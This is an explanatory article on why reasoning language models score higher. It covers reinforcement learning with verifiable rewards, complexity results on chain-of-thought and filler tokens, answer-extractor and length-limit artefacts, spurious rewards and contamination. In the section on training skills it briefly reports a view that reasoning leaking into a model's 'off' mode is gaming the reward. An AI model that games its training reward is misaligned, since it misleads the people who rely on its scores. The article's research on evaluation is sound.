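# Inferring why reasoning models perform better from their behaviour alone

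## What reasoning models do and what their scores leave open

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before its final answer. Such models usually score higher on mathematics, programming and multi-step puzzles when they write that text than when they answer at once. OpenAI made the approach popular with its o1 model in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe with its R1 model in January 2025. Most people who study the gain see only the model's answers, a count of the text generated and sometimes the text itself, and try to infer from these why the score rose. Different causes can produce the same rise, so researchers have had to devise experiments to distinguish them.

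### Tokens, traces and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In each forward pass, the model runs the text so far through its layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts another pass. Since the number of layers is fixed, a model that must answer in the next token has the same depth of computation for a hard question as for an easy one. A model that first writes 500 tokens gets 500 more passes and 500 tokens of new text to read. In ordinary use the extra passes and the extra text always come together, which causes much of the difficulty in explaining why reasoning models perform better.

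The text before the answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a 2026 guide to these models, Raschka cautions against taking the word "reasoning" literally, because it means only that the model outputs a trace that works through the task step by step. Users could get such traces from older models by asking for them in the prompt, but a reasoning model writes one without being asked.

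Developers mostly instil the habit through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer (a symbolic mathematics checker, say, or a set of tests for code), and training makes the outputs that earned a reward more likely. For DeepSeek-R1, Raschka gives the reward as

R_total = R_accuracy + R_format

where the accuracy term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the format term pays the model for putting its trace between a pair of markers. DeepSeek did not grade the trace itself. Backtracking and self-correction appeared anyway, even in R1-Zero, a variant that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. One detail of this recipe matters for everything that follows: a checking program can reward only an answer that it can find. The training that may teach a model to solve problems also teaches it to put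 its answers where a program will look.

R1 had no way to turn its reasoning off, but later "hybrid" models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, let users do so. When a user turns reasoning off in Qwen3, the software begins the model's reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model goes straight to the answer. It does this because Qwen's developers fine-tuned it on some examples with a reasoning trace and others with an empty block.

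Effort settings such as low, medium and high usually work by adding a label to the prompt, which the model has learned in training to associate with a certain length of reasoning trace. For Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, the label is a number between 0 and 1, and training deducted more reward per generated token when the number was lower. Moonshot trained nine specialist models for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three effort levels and three domains, then merged their behaviour into a single model. Low and high effort therefore use the same model weights but can produce behaviours that developers trained separately.

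### What providers expose and hide

How much an outside researcher can observe depends on what a provider's programming interface returns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of a Claude model. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning tokens, and Google's *Gemini thinking* offers only summaries next to an encrypted record. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes the opposite policy, with the chain of thought returned as ordinary text. In the second half of 2026 the position was this:

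| Provider and models | Reasoning trace | Count of reasoning tokens | Can users turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Summary on request, otherwise an empty field | Reported | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Summary on request | Reported | No |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Summary on request | Reported | No, the lowest level is "low" |
| DeepSeek: V4 | Full text | Countable from the text | Yes |

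The reasoning summaries are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic uses a different model to write them, and the reasoning model never receives them. Researchers also can't edit a Claude trace and feed it back to see whether the answer changes, because the interface accepts only the original, encrypted version. Experiments that alter the reasoning need a model with an editable trace, which in practice usually means an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

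Token counts are more useful, though they measure only length. A sample usage record in *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of OpenAI's guide, shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the user never saw about 86% of what the model wrote. The counts have not always been reliable. In 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the number of characters each model returned with the number of tokens its provider billed. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, a normal rate for text. OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned about 0.3, which suggests that users were getting a summary. Some providers' separate counts of reasoning tokens covered only the summary, and others exceeded the length of the whole output, so Nous Research used total billed tokens to measure effort instead.

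Several smaller details can spoil a comparison. Reasoning tokens count toward the limit on output length, so a response can hit the limit before any visible answer appears. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for this reason. The setting a researcher requests may also differ from the one that runs. For example, DeepSeek treats a request for "xhigh" effort on its V4 Flash model as "high". In Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, which covers an older control, the token budget is a target that the model can undershoot. Google warns that the "minimal" level on earlier Gemini models does not guarantee that thinking is off.

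### Five explanations of a gain

If a model scores higher with a trace than without one, the extra computation might be responsible. Each token of the trace adds a forward pass, and later passes can use what the model computed internally at earlier positions as well as the words written there. If computation were the whole explanation, meaningless text of the same length should help just as much.

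Another possible explanation is that the content of the written steps improves the answer. A model that has written "17 × 24 = 408" can read 408 back a line later. If so, padding should not help, and a wrong number planted in the trace should often damage the answer. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether computation or content explains the improvement in 25 models, partly by comparing shorter and longer solutions that followed the same plan, and concluded that neither is enough on its own.

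Better use of several attempts could also raise the score without making any single attempt better. Take a model that has a 60% chance of being right on every question, independently at each try. Ask it seven times and accept whatever answer at least four tries agree on. The chance that four or more of the seven are correct is

Σ (k = 4 to 7) C(7,k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(7−k) ≈ 0.71

so voting alone adds eleven points. A perfect judge that could recognise a correct attempt would do far better, since the chance that at least one of seven tries is correct (pass@7, in the usual notation) is 1 − 0.4^7, or 99.8%. But an average of 60% could equally come from a model that always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong, and that model would gain nothing from either method. A single long trace can contain something similar, when the model tries one approach, drops it and tries another. Providers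 can add attempts out of sight as well. OpenAI describes its "pro" mode as performing "more model work", a phrase that fits one longer trace as well as several traces compared.

Skills acquired in training may explain part of the gain when a reasoning model is compared with the base model it was trained from. RLVR may have taught the model methods it lacked, in which case part of the gain should survive when the trace is short or missing. Or it may have increased how often the model uses methods it already had. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) argues for keeping these two possibilities apart. Its experiments applied reinforcement learning to hybrid models with thinking switched off, and much of the improvement came from reasoning that had spread into the "off" mode. *Thinking Leakage* (2026), a separate study, cites one group of researchers who regard this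 as gaming the reward and another who regard it as unlocking latent ability.

The last candidate explanation is that reasoning affects whether a benchmark picks up the model's answers. Benchmark scores depend on an answer extractor, the program that finds the model's answer in its output. If reasoning changes how a model formats its answers, whether it finishes them within the length limit, or whether the extractor can read them, the score changes even when the model solves the same number of problems.

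These explanations can all be true at once. A round of RLVR could plausibly lengthen the traces, improve the steps in them, encourage checking and tidy up the answers, and a single accuracy figure would reflect only the combined effect.

### Two ways from 60 to 70

In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 100 word problems with thinking off, and the extractor counts 60 correct answers. With thinking on, it counts 70.

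The score is a product of several quantities:

score = 100 × f × c × a

Here f is the share of responses that reach an answer before the length limit, c is the share of those answers that are correct, and a is the share of correct answers that the extractor recognises. This assumes that the extractor never credits a wrong answer. In both cases below, every response finishes, so f = 1. In the computation case, the model solves 60 problems with thinking off and 70 with it on, because the extra passes let it solve ten more, and the extractor recognises every correct answer. In the reading case, the model solves 70 problems both times. With thinking off, it ends ten of its correct responses with a sentence such as "so she pays twelve dollars", which the extractor misses because it looks for a number in a box. With thinking on, the model puts its answers in the box.

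| | Solved, thinking off | Counted, thinking off | Solved and counted, thinking on | Thinking-off run after a person rereads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation case | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Reading case | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Both cases produce the same two scores. Token counts do not distinguish them, since the model writes more with thinking on in either case. A larger benchmark would make the estimate of the ten-point gain more precise, but it would not show what caused the gain. The same ten questions could even change from wrong to right in both cases.

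A researcher can distinguish the two cases without new model runs by rescoring the saved outputs from the thinking-off run, by hand or with a more tolerant extractor. The count stays at 60 in the computation case but rises to 70 in the reading case, where the gain disappears. The thinking-on outputs should be rescored the same way, because a tolerant extractor may find missed answers there too. If the scores became 66 and 74, eight points of gain would remain. A tolerant extractor may also credit a number that the model mentioned but did not settle on. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, scored answers both strictly and by content, then had people check the answers that only the content scoring had accepted. The checkers confirmed 98.1% of them.

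If the count stays at 60, the researcher has ruled out little besides misreading. The model did solve ten more problems, but the written steps or a second attempt could explain the gain as well as the extra computation could. To argue that computation was responsible, the researcher would need another condition with as many tokens as the trace but no useful words.

Rereading the responses also cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote. If the model had been on course to solve 80 problems with thinking on, but the length limit had cut off ten of those responses, the score would again have been 70. A true gain of 20 points would then have looked like a gain of 10, and only a new run with a higher limit would reveal the difference.

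### Why a thinking switch changes several things at once

In the reading case, the answer format changed along with thinking and could explain the result by itself, which makes it a confound. The usual remedy is an ablation, in which researchers remove one factor, keep everything else the same and compare the results. A provider's thinking switch looks like a ready-made ablation, since the same weights answer the same question with thinking on and off.

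Comparing a model's scores with thinking on and off can't isolate why thinking helps, because the switch changes many things at once. Turning thinking off removes the extra forward passes, the written steps and any second attempts. It also changes the input, since Anthropic writes the thinking configuration into the prompt and Qwen3's software inserts an empty block. It selects a style of answer that developers trained on different examples, and it frees room under the length limit. It can also change the output format. Anthropic warns that with thinking disabled, Claude Opus 5 occasionally leaves internal tags in its visible text or writes a command to an outside tool as plain text.

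Switching thinking off also often fails to remove the reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. With thinking on, it scored 63% and averaged about 11,400 tokens per response. With thinking off, it scored 24% and still averaged about 4,060 tokens, more than twice the length of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. A second language model, used as a judge, classified 92 to 100% of the thinking-off responses from three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks as containing reasoning. The 39-point difference is therefore between a lot of reasoning and a moderate amount. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the "off" mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking. Google Cloud warns customers that Gemini 2.5 Flash may produce reasoning-style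 text even with a thinking budget of zero.

The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on what the researcher accepts as a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues compared two baselines. In one, they asked the model for only its final answer. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room to reason. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought prompting scored 2.7 points higher on a mathematics benchmark than the first baseline and 16.0 points higher than the second. They also examined 20 published comparisons, 16 of which had done nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the baseline.

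The forced answer is the better ablation of the two, but it is imperfect because it also fixes the answer's format, and one model in the study behaved unusually when the researchers began its reply. It also cannot be used on many current models. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has rejected requests that begin the model's reply. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also cannot be run with thinking off. For these two models, an outside researcher can instead ask for a short answer or choose the lowest effort setting, at which the model determines whether to reason.

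## Theory: what extra tokens can and cannot compute

If the input is long enough, there are problems that no language model can solve when it has to answer at once, however it was trained. Complexity theorists have worked out which ones, and their results divide the computation explanation in two. Extra tokens can let a model do more work in parallel or take more steps in sequence, but meaningless text only allows more parallel work.

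### Why one pass allows only so many steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Each update can use what the layer below computed at that position and at all earlier ones. Updates within a layer don't depend on one another, so the hardware can do them all at once.

Suppose a prompt contains a table that sends each number from 1 to 100 to some other number, and asks where 7 ends up after 50 lookups. If 7 leads to 42, the model can't look up 42 until it has found 42. In the most direct method, the first layer finds 42, the second finds where 42 leads, and a four-layer model runs out of layers after four lookups. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process without increasing the number of layers.

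If the model may write, its top layer produces "42", and the next pass starts at the bottom layer with 42 as an input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth to zero. Writing fifty results gives the model fifty passes through its layers. The written token is the only route from the top layer back to the bottom, because layer 3 can read only what layer 2 produced at earlier positions, and the same limit applies to every other layer.

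A transformer can sometimes do more sequential steps than it has layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that for one kind of repeated lookup, k steps need only about log₂ k layers. One layer works out where two lookups lead from every starting point, the next combines those results to cover four lookups, and the number keeps doubling with each layer. By the paper's formula, 1,000 lookups would take 11 layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps small transformers could manage when multiplying a series of permutations (reorderings of a fixed set of objects) without writing anything down. A two-layer model kept the running product correct for about 8 steps, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110.

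### TC0, P and the number of written steps

TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by shallow circuits, which are networks of simple gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. As the input length n grows, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same. Counting, adding and multiplying are all in TC0. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It includes long calculations in which every step depends on the last. The results below assume the standard conjecture that P is larger than TC0.

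Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, classified idealised transformers by how many tokens they may write before answering:

- With no written tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0.
- With a number of tokens proportional to log n, it gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help.
- With a number proportional to n, it can do whatever a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input, such as tracking a long series of permutations.
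- With a number that grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

Li and colleagues explained the power of extra tokens with a construction in which the model writes the output of one gate per token. T tokens are therefore enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep it is.

A model trained on worked solutions sees more information than one trained on answers alone, which could explain a gain even if depth played no part. To control for this, they also trained small transformers that received the intermediate results as training targets but could not write them down and read them back. On permutations of five objects, these models mostly scored about 20%, the rate for guessing among five numbers, while models that wrote out the running result solved the task. On addition modulo 7, which splits into parallel parts, the intermediate targets were enough for shallow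 models to do well at moderate lengths.

Written steps can be an efficient way to compute. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that several kinds of transformer can use them to run textbook algorithms, such as sorting, with an overhead that grows only as a power of log n.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. The task is to apply L functions in turn, each to the output of the one before. A model with L layers fails on long prompts unless its size grows as a power of the prompt length. A modest-sized model with one more layer succeeds, and so does a modest-sized single-layer model that writes out L steps. But Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B,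 which has 28 layers, the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of about 10^(10^34) tokens or more.

### Meaningless tokens add width

If the 50 written lookup results are replaced with 50 dots, the model has 50 more positions in which to compute at every layer. But the researcher chose the dots in advance, so they don't carry any result from the top layer back to the bottom. The prompt and its dots go through the same number of layers as the prompt alone, so the dots add width but not depth. The model therefore remains within TC0 even if the number of dots grows as a power of n.

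Width can still help a great deal. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a task called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, where 10 counts as 0 and nothing carries over. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both places. A list of 12 strings contains 220 triples, but no triple's sum depends on another's, so a model with enough width can check them all in parallel. One dot can add up a pair at one layer and look for a matching third string at the next. The final position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

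Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. With lists of six three-digit strings, the models learned the task with or without filler dots. With lists of 12, they scored 100% with dots and 66%, which is close to chance, without them. The models without dots had trained for five times as many steps. In a second task, the models counted pairs that added up to zero, but only the last token of the input showed how the digits had been scrambled. The best run scored 78.7% when it answered immediately, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with a written trace.

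Training the models to use the dots was hard. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training examples contained a worked trace that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, which in effect showed the model what to compute at each dot. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots. They also tried worked traces that moved on to a triple's second digits only if its first digits added to zero. Later steps in these traces depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. With these traces, the models did not learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

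Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, later proved that idealised transformers with enough padding (filler tokens) can solve every problem in TC0 and nothing outside it. To solve problems outside TC0, a model had to repeat a block of its layers more times as the input grew, which adds depth. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that such results depend on depth and numerical precision, but depend little on the type of attention or the width of the model.

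London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that pause tokens make a transformer strictly more powerful if it stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits. They could not prove the same for a model whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also trained two-layer models to judge whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, while with them it held up on far longer strings. But these models too needed intermediate targets in training, and when they were given only the final answers, no version beat chance at any length.

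Tokens that mean nothing to a person are not always filler. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in short sequences of invented tokens reserved for that purpose. The models matched written reasoning on several benchmarks with as little as one-eleventh of the tokens. They chose each token and read it back, so the tokens could carry results forward.

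### What each explanation predicts

3SUM splits into parts that a model can handle in parallel, but repeated lookup and long products of permutations do not within a fixed number of layers. He and colleagues trained small models to multiply series of permutations drawn from a set of 60, writing the running product after each step. These models were always right on series of up to 128 permutations. When filler replaced the running products, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Other models that learned to write only some of the running products stayed at chance.

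On such problems, computation and content are no longer rival explanations, because the written result is what makes the next step of computation possible. The prediction that meaningless text should help as much as a trace, if computation is the cause, holds only for parallel work. The candidate explanations then lead to different expectations for the two kinds of problem:

| Source of the gain | 3SUM | Long repeated lookup |
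|---|---|---|
| Extra parallel computation | Dots help about as much as a trace | Dots do not help |
| Written results that the model reads back | A trace helps and dots do not | A trace helps if it is long enough for the number of lookups, and dots do not |
| Several attempts | A vote over separate short answers also helps | A vote does not help, because each short answer is a guess |
| Skills from training | The trained model also improves without a trace | The trained model does not improve without a trace |
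| Answers that are easier to extract | Rescoring removes the gain | Rescoring removes the gain |

The first row assumes that the model has learned to use dots. If dots don't help on 3SUM, the model may have no use for extra width, or it may not have learned to use it in training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler does help several open-weight models.

### The same problem in psychology

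Psychologists had a similar difficulty inferring mental processes from response times. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits and then judge whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds, which suggested that people checked the digits one at a time. In papers from 1971 onwards, James Townsend proved that parallel processes can produce exactly the same response times as serial ones.

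Suppose people compare all n digits at once, dividing a fixed processing capacity v among the comparisons still under way. Suppose also that finishing times are exponential, meaning the chance of finishing in the next instant never changes. The wait for the next comparison to finish then averages 1/v, however many remain. Finishing all n takes n/v on average, so the mean time grows linearly with n. A serial search that spends an average of 1/v on each digit has the same mean. If its times are also exponential, it has the same distribution too, so more trials would not distinguish the two.

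A different experiment can. In 1995, Townsend and Nozawa described one in which the experimenter makes each of two items easy or hard, independently of the other. Suppose an easy item takes 100 milliseconds, a hard one takes 150, and the person has to finish both.

| | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Both hard − 2 × one hard + both easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| Parallel | 100 | 150 | 150 | −50 |

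A second hard item adds another 50 milliseconds in the serial case but nothing in the parallel case, because the person is already waiting for the first. If finishing either item were enough, the second hard item would add 50 milliseconds in the parallel case. The method depends on each change slowing only its own item.

Parallel work and serial steps could both produce the same curve of accuracy against token count, just as both could produce Sternberg's straight line. Researchers can better distinguish them by varying the number of independent parts in a problem separately from the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, or by changing what the tokens contain while keeping their number fixed. Turning thinking on or off does not meet Townsend and Nozawa's condition that each manipulation affect only one process, because it changes several at once.

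### What a model could compute and what it learns

The theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, which training may not find. He and colleagues' tests included one set of permutations whose products a shallow circuit can always compute, so a model needs no written steps for them. Models trained without written steps still got only a quarter of the series of 128 permutations right.

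The gap between capacity and learning also complicates results on ordinary benchmarks. Kurtulush tested three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They scored 14 to 40% when limited to 32 tokens for the answer, and 74 to 94% when they could write out their reasoning. On two multiple-choice benchmarks that mostly require recall, writing out the reasoning added less than five points. One would expect this pattern if written steps supply serial depth, but the benchmarks were only roughly sorted into serial and parallel. When another language model classified individual questions, its agreement with the benchmark labels was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

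But GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, and the models have 28 to 64 layers. An eight-layer model that He and colleagues trained specifically to multiply permutations managed about 110 steps in one pass. A step of arithmetic may well use more layers than a product of two permutations, but the low scores more likely reflect what the models tested on GSM8K learned to do in one pass than what their architecture allows. Training also mattered for Pfau and colleagues' models. On lists of 14, with the same architecture and the same dots, accuracy was about 71% after training on dots alone and at least 98% when the training also included worked pair sums.

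## Scoring the same outputs again: answer format, cut-off answers and weak baselines

Whether extra computation or written content explains a gain matters only if the model is giving more correct answers. In several prominent cases, much of the reported gain came from how a program read the answers, from a length limit, or from a base model that had scored lower than it should have.

### One set of outputs, two extractors

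In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the gain from RLVR depends on where a model writes its answer. On a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with RLVR ends by putting the letter B in a box, using a typesetting command that often marks the final answer in mathematical text. Both answers are right, but an extractor that looks only for a box credits only the trained model.

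Lyu ran both models on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and scored the outputs twice. The first extractor came from public evaluation code. Lyu wrote the second, the fixed extractor, to accept an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or on a line of its own. If it finds no answer, it marks the question wrong, because dropping such questions could flatter a model that leaves the hard ones unanswered. The two scorings split the gain as follows:

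reported gain = trained accuracy − base accuracy, both read by the public extractor

fixed-extractor gain = trained accuracy − base accuracy, both read by the fixed extractor

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain ÷ reported gain

On ARC-Challenge, the gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6 points.

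Even 9.8 was probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Many of the 56 did contain the right answer, often as the full text of an option on its own line. A third extractor recognised 43 of them, and with it the gain almost vanished:

| Where the extractor looks | Gain on the same outputs (points) |
|---|---|
| Last box only | +30.6 |
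| Box, stated answer or separate line (Lyu's fixed extractor) | +9.8 |
| Box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons across three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics and four pairs of base and trained models, each model with about seven billion parameters. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so the format share was 82%. This happened because the trained models boxed their answers more often. Among responses with a readable answer, 58% of the trained models' contained a box, compared with 27% of the base models'. The box-only extractors showed almost no format gain on free-form mathematics problems, where both kinds of model boxed nearly every answer.

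Since Lyu's extractor could have been biased, language models also read 2,720 of the responses, without being shown the correct answer or which model had written each one. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%. The fixed extractor had found answers at almost equal rates, 87% for the base models and 88% for the trained ones. But among the responses where it found nothing, the readers found a correct answer in 52% of those from the trained models and 39% of those from the base models. Equal answer rates are a useful check, but they don't guarantee that an extractor is equally accurate for both models.

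The 82% is not an estimate for RLVR in general. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks the extractors' developers had not used them for, so the figure does not measure how much of any published gain was false. It also comes from one family of releases. On a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe, DAPO, the format share was only 2%, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. That base model already boxed its answer almost every time it was asked to. With only one such pair, we can't tell whether the size, the recipe or the base model made the difference. Published results could still contain a format gain. Of 17 comparable results Lyu found in recent releases, 13 relied on a program to extract answers from generated text.

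The choice of extractor also affects a single model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K with three extractors. Accuracy was 90.4% when the extractor took the last number in the response and 87.9% when it required a particular marker before the answer. It was 54.6% with a looser rule, which sometimes extracted an intermediate calculation instead of the final answer.

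### Answers that the length limit cuts off

To measure how far a length limit can lower a score, Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits, keeping the prompts and scoring the same:

| Length limit (tokens) | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A low limit does even more harm with thinking on. In a separate run with thinking on and a 256-token limit, the same model scored 8.4%. It used all 256 tokens on the trace, and the limit cut off every response. Someone who carelessly compared this score with the 51.55% above would conclude that thinking had lowered it by 43 points.

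Verma made a similar mistake when testing whether asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format, makes a model less accurate. Qwen3-8B normally scores about 92% on GSM8K, but it scored 27.2% in the free-form condition because Verma had left thinking on and the length limit cut off the traces before they reached an answer. The book attributes the apparent 27-point format effect to this limit. With thinking off, free-form accuracy was 90.9%, and asking for JSON raised it to 95.1%.

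The error was easy to spot because Qwen3-8B's usual score was well known. With an unfamiliar model or a new benchmark, 27.2% might have looked plausible. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 19.9% to 59.6% on GSM8K when the limit rose from 256 to 512 tokens. Most of the traces at 256 tokens had not reached a final answer, but someone who saw only the two scores might have attributed the gain to longer reasoning.

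Format and length problems can also occur together. *CleanScore* (2026), an audit of whether models had seen benchmark questions in training, set a response limit of 320 tokens in advance. The limit cut off 41% of the responses from one Qwen model and 30% from another. Those two models also wrote the expected answer phrase in fewer than 9% of responses, because they put their answers in a box instead. The audit reran both models with a limit of 768 tokens and an extractor that accepted boxed answers, and no responses were cut off. It reported the new results beside the original ones so readers could see how much the correction mattered.

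Comparisons with thinking on and off need the same check in both modes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) allowed two Qwen3 models 32,768 tokens per response and compared how often each gave a gradable answer in the two modes. For both models, the rates agreed to within Althoubi's preset tolerance of 2% on all five benchmarks, and none was below 92%. Missing answers could therefore explain only a small difference in accuracy between the modes. Experiments that replace a trace with filler tokens also need this check, since filler can disrupt the format of the answer.

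### Rewards that say little about the right answer

A gain is also overstated if the base model's score is too low. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
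|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training had strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 61% of those responses and 28% of the others. After training with the uninformative rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its responses. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code. Making it begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" also raised its score by 15 points without any training. Llama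 and OLMo models, which had no such useful habit, mostly failed to improve with the same rewards.

Shao and colleagues use the training algorithm to explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. But a rule called clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can never hit it, because the limit would be 1.02. The rule therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones. The gain did not appear when the researchers changed the batch sizes so that clipping never took effect. But when they deleted the rule from the code instead, results varied widely and some runs improved by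 chance, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete. In a 2026 revision, they wrote that large gains of this kind on Qwen models need not mean the models have become more capable.

Rewarding boxed answers raised the score by 13.8 points, but this experiment doesn't establish that the gain came purely from format. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses that contained Python, the improvement disappeared, which suggests that the extra code had mattered. However, this change also discouraged the model's most accurate method, and the loss could have hidden a gain from answers becoming easier for the grader to read. Using a second extractor to score the outputs from before and after training would help separate the effect of format from that of code.

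Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement learning papers, including this one, in their 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. In most of the papers, the reported score for the base model was well below the figure in its official release or in a standardised evaluation. In several, the trained model's reported score was lower than the base model's score in a proper evaluation. They suggested that answer formats, extractors, sampling settings and length limits could account for the low baselines.

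Other groups had measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500. Against that baseline, the model rewarded for boxes shows no gain, and the model rewarded at random gains about 7 points instead of 21. But this compares scores from different set-ups, and a better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too, so a fair comparison would test the trained and untrained models under the same improved conditions. Shao and colleagues reported that their results held across several prompts, but they also found that the baseline was very unstable. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt of meaningless placeholder text that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards.

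### Test questions seen in training

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions (contamination). Rescoring does not detect this, since a remembered answer is still correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that uninformative rewards appeared to work because of contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training with these rewards activates memorised answers. For its tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But switching from words to code could produce the same change, so this selection alone cannot show that memory was responsible.

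*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that random rewards can help without contamination. Its researchers checked that their training sets were not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is some evidence against overlap, though the list may not reveal every copy of a problem on the web.

Newer questions provide a better test. On the 2024 AIME, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 10 points. On the 2025 exam, which came out after the model's training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while rewards for correct answers did clearly better. Memorisation would explain this. However, each year's exam has only 30 questions, and the new ones may also have suited the model's usual approach less well.

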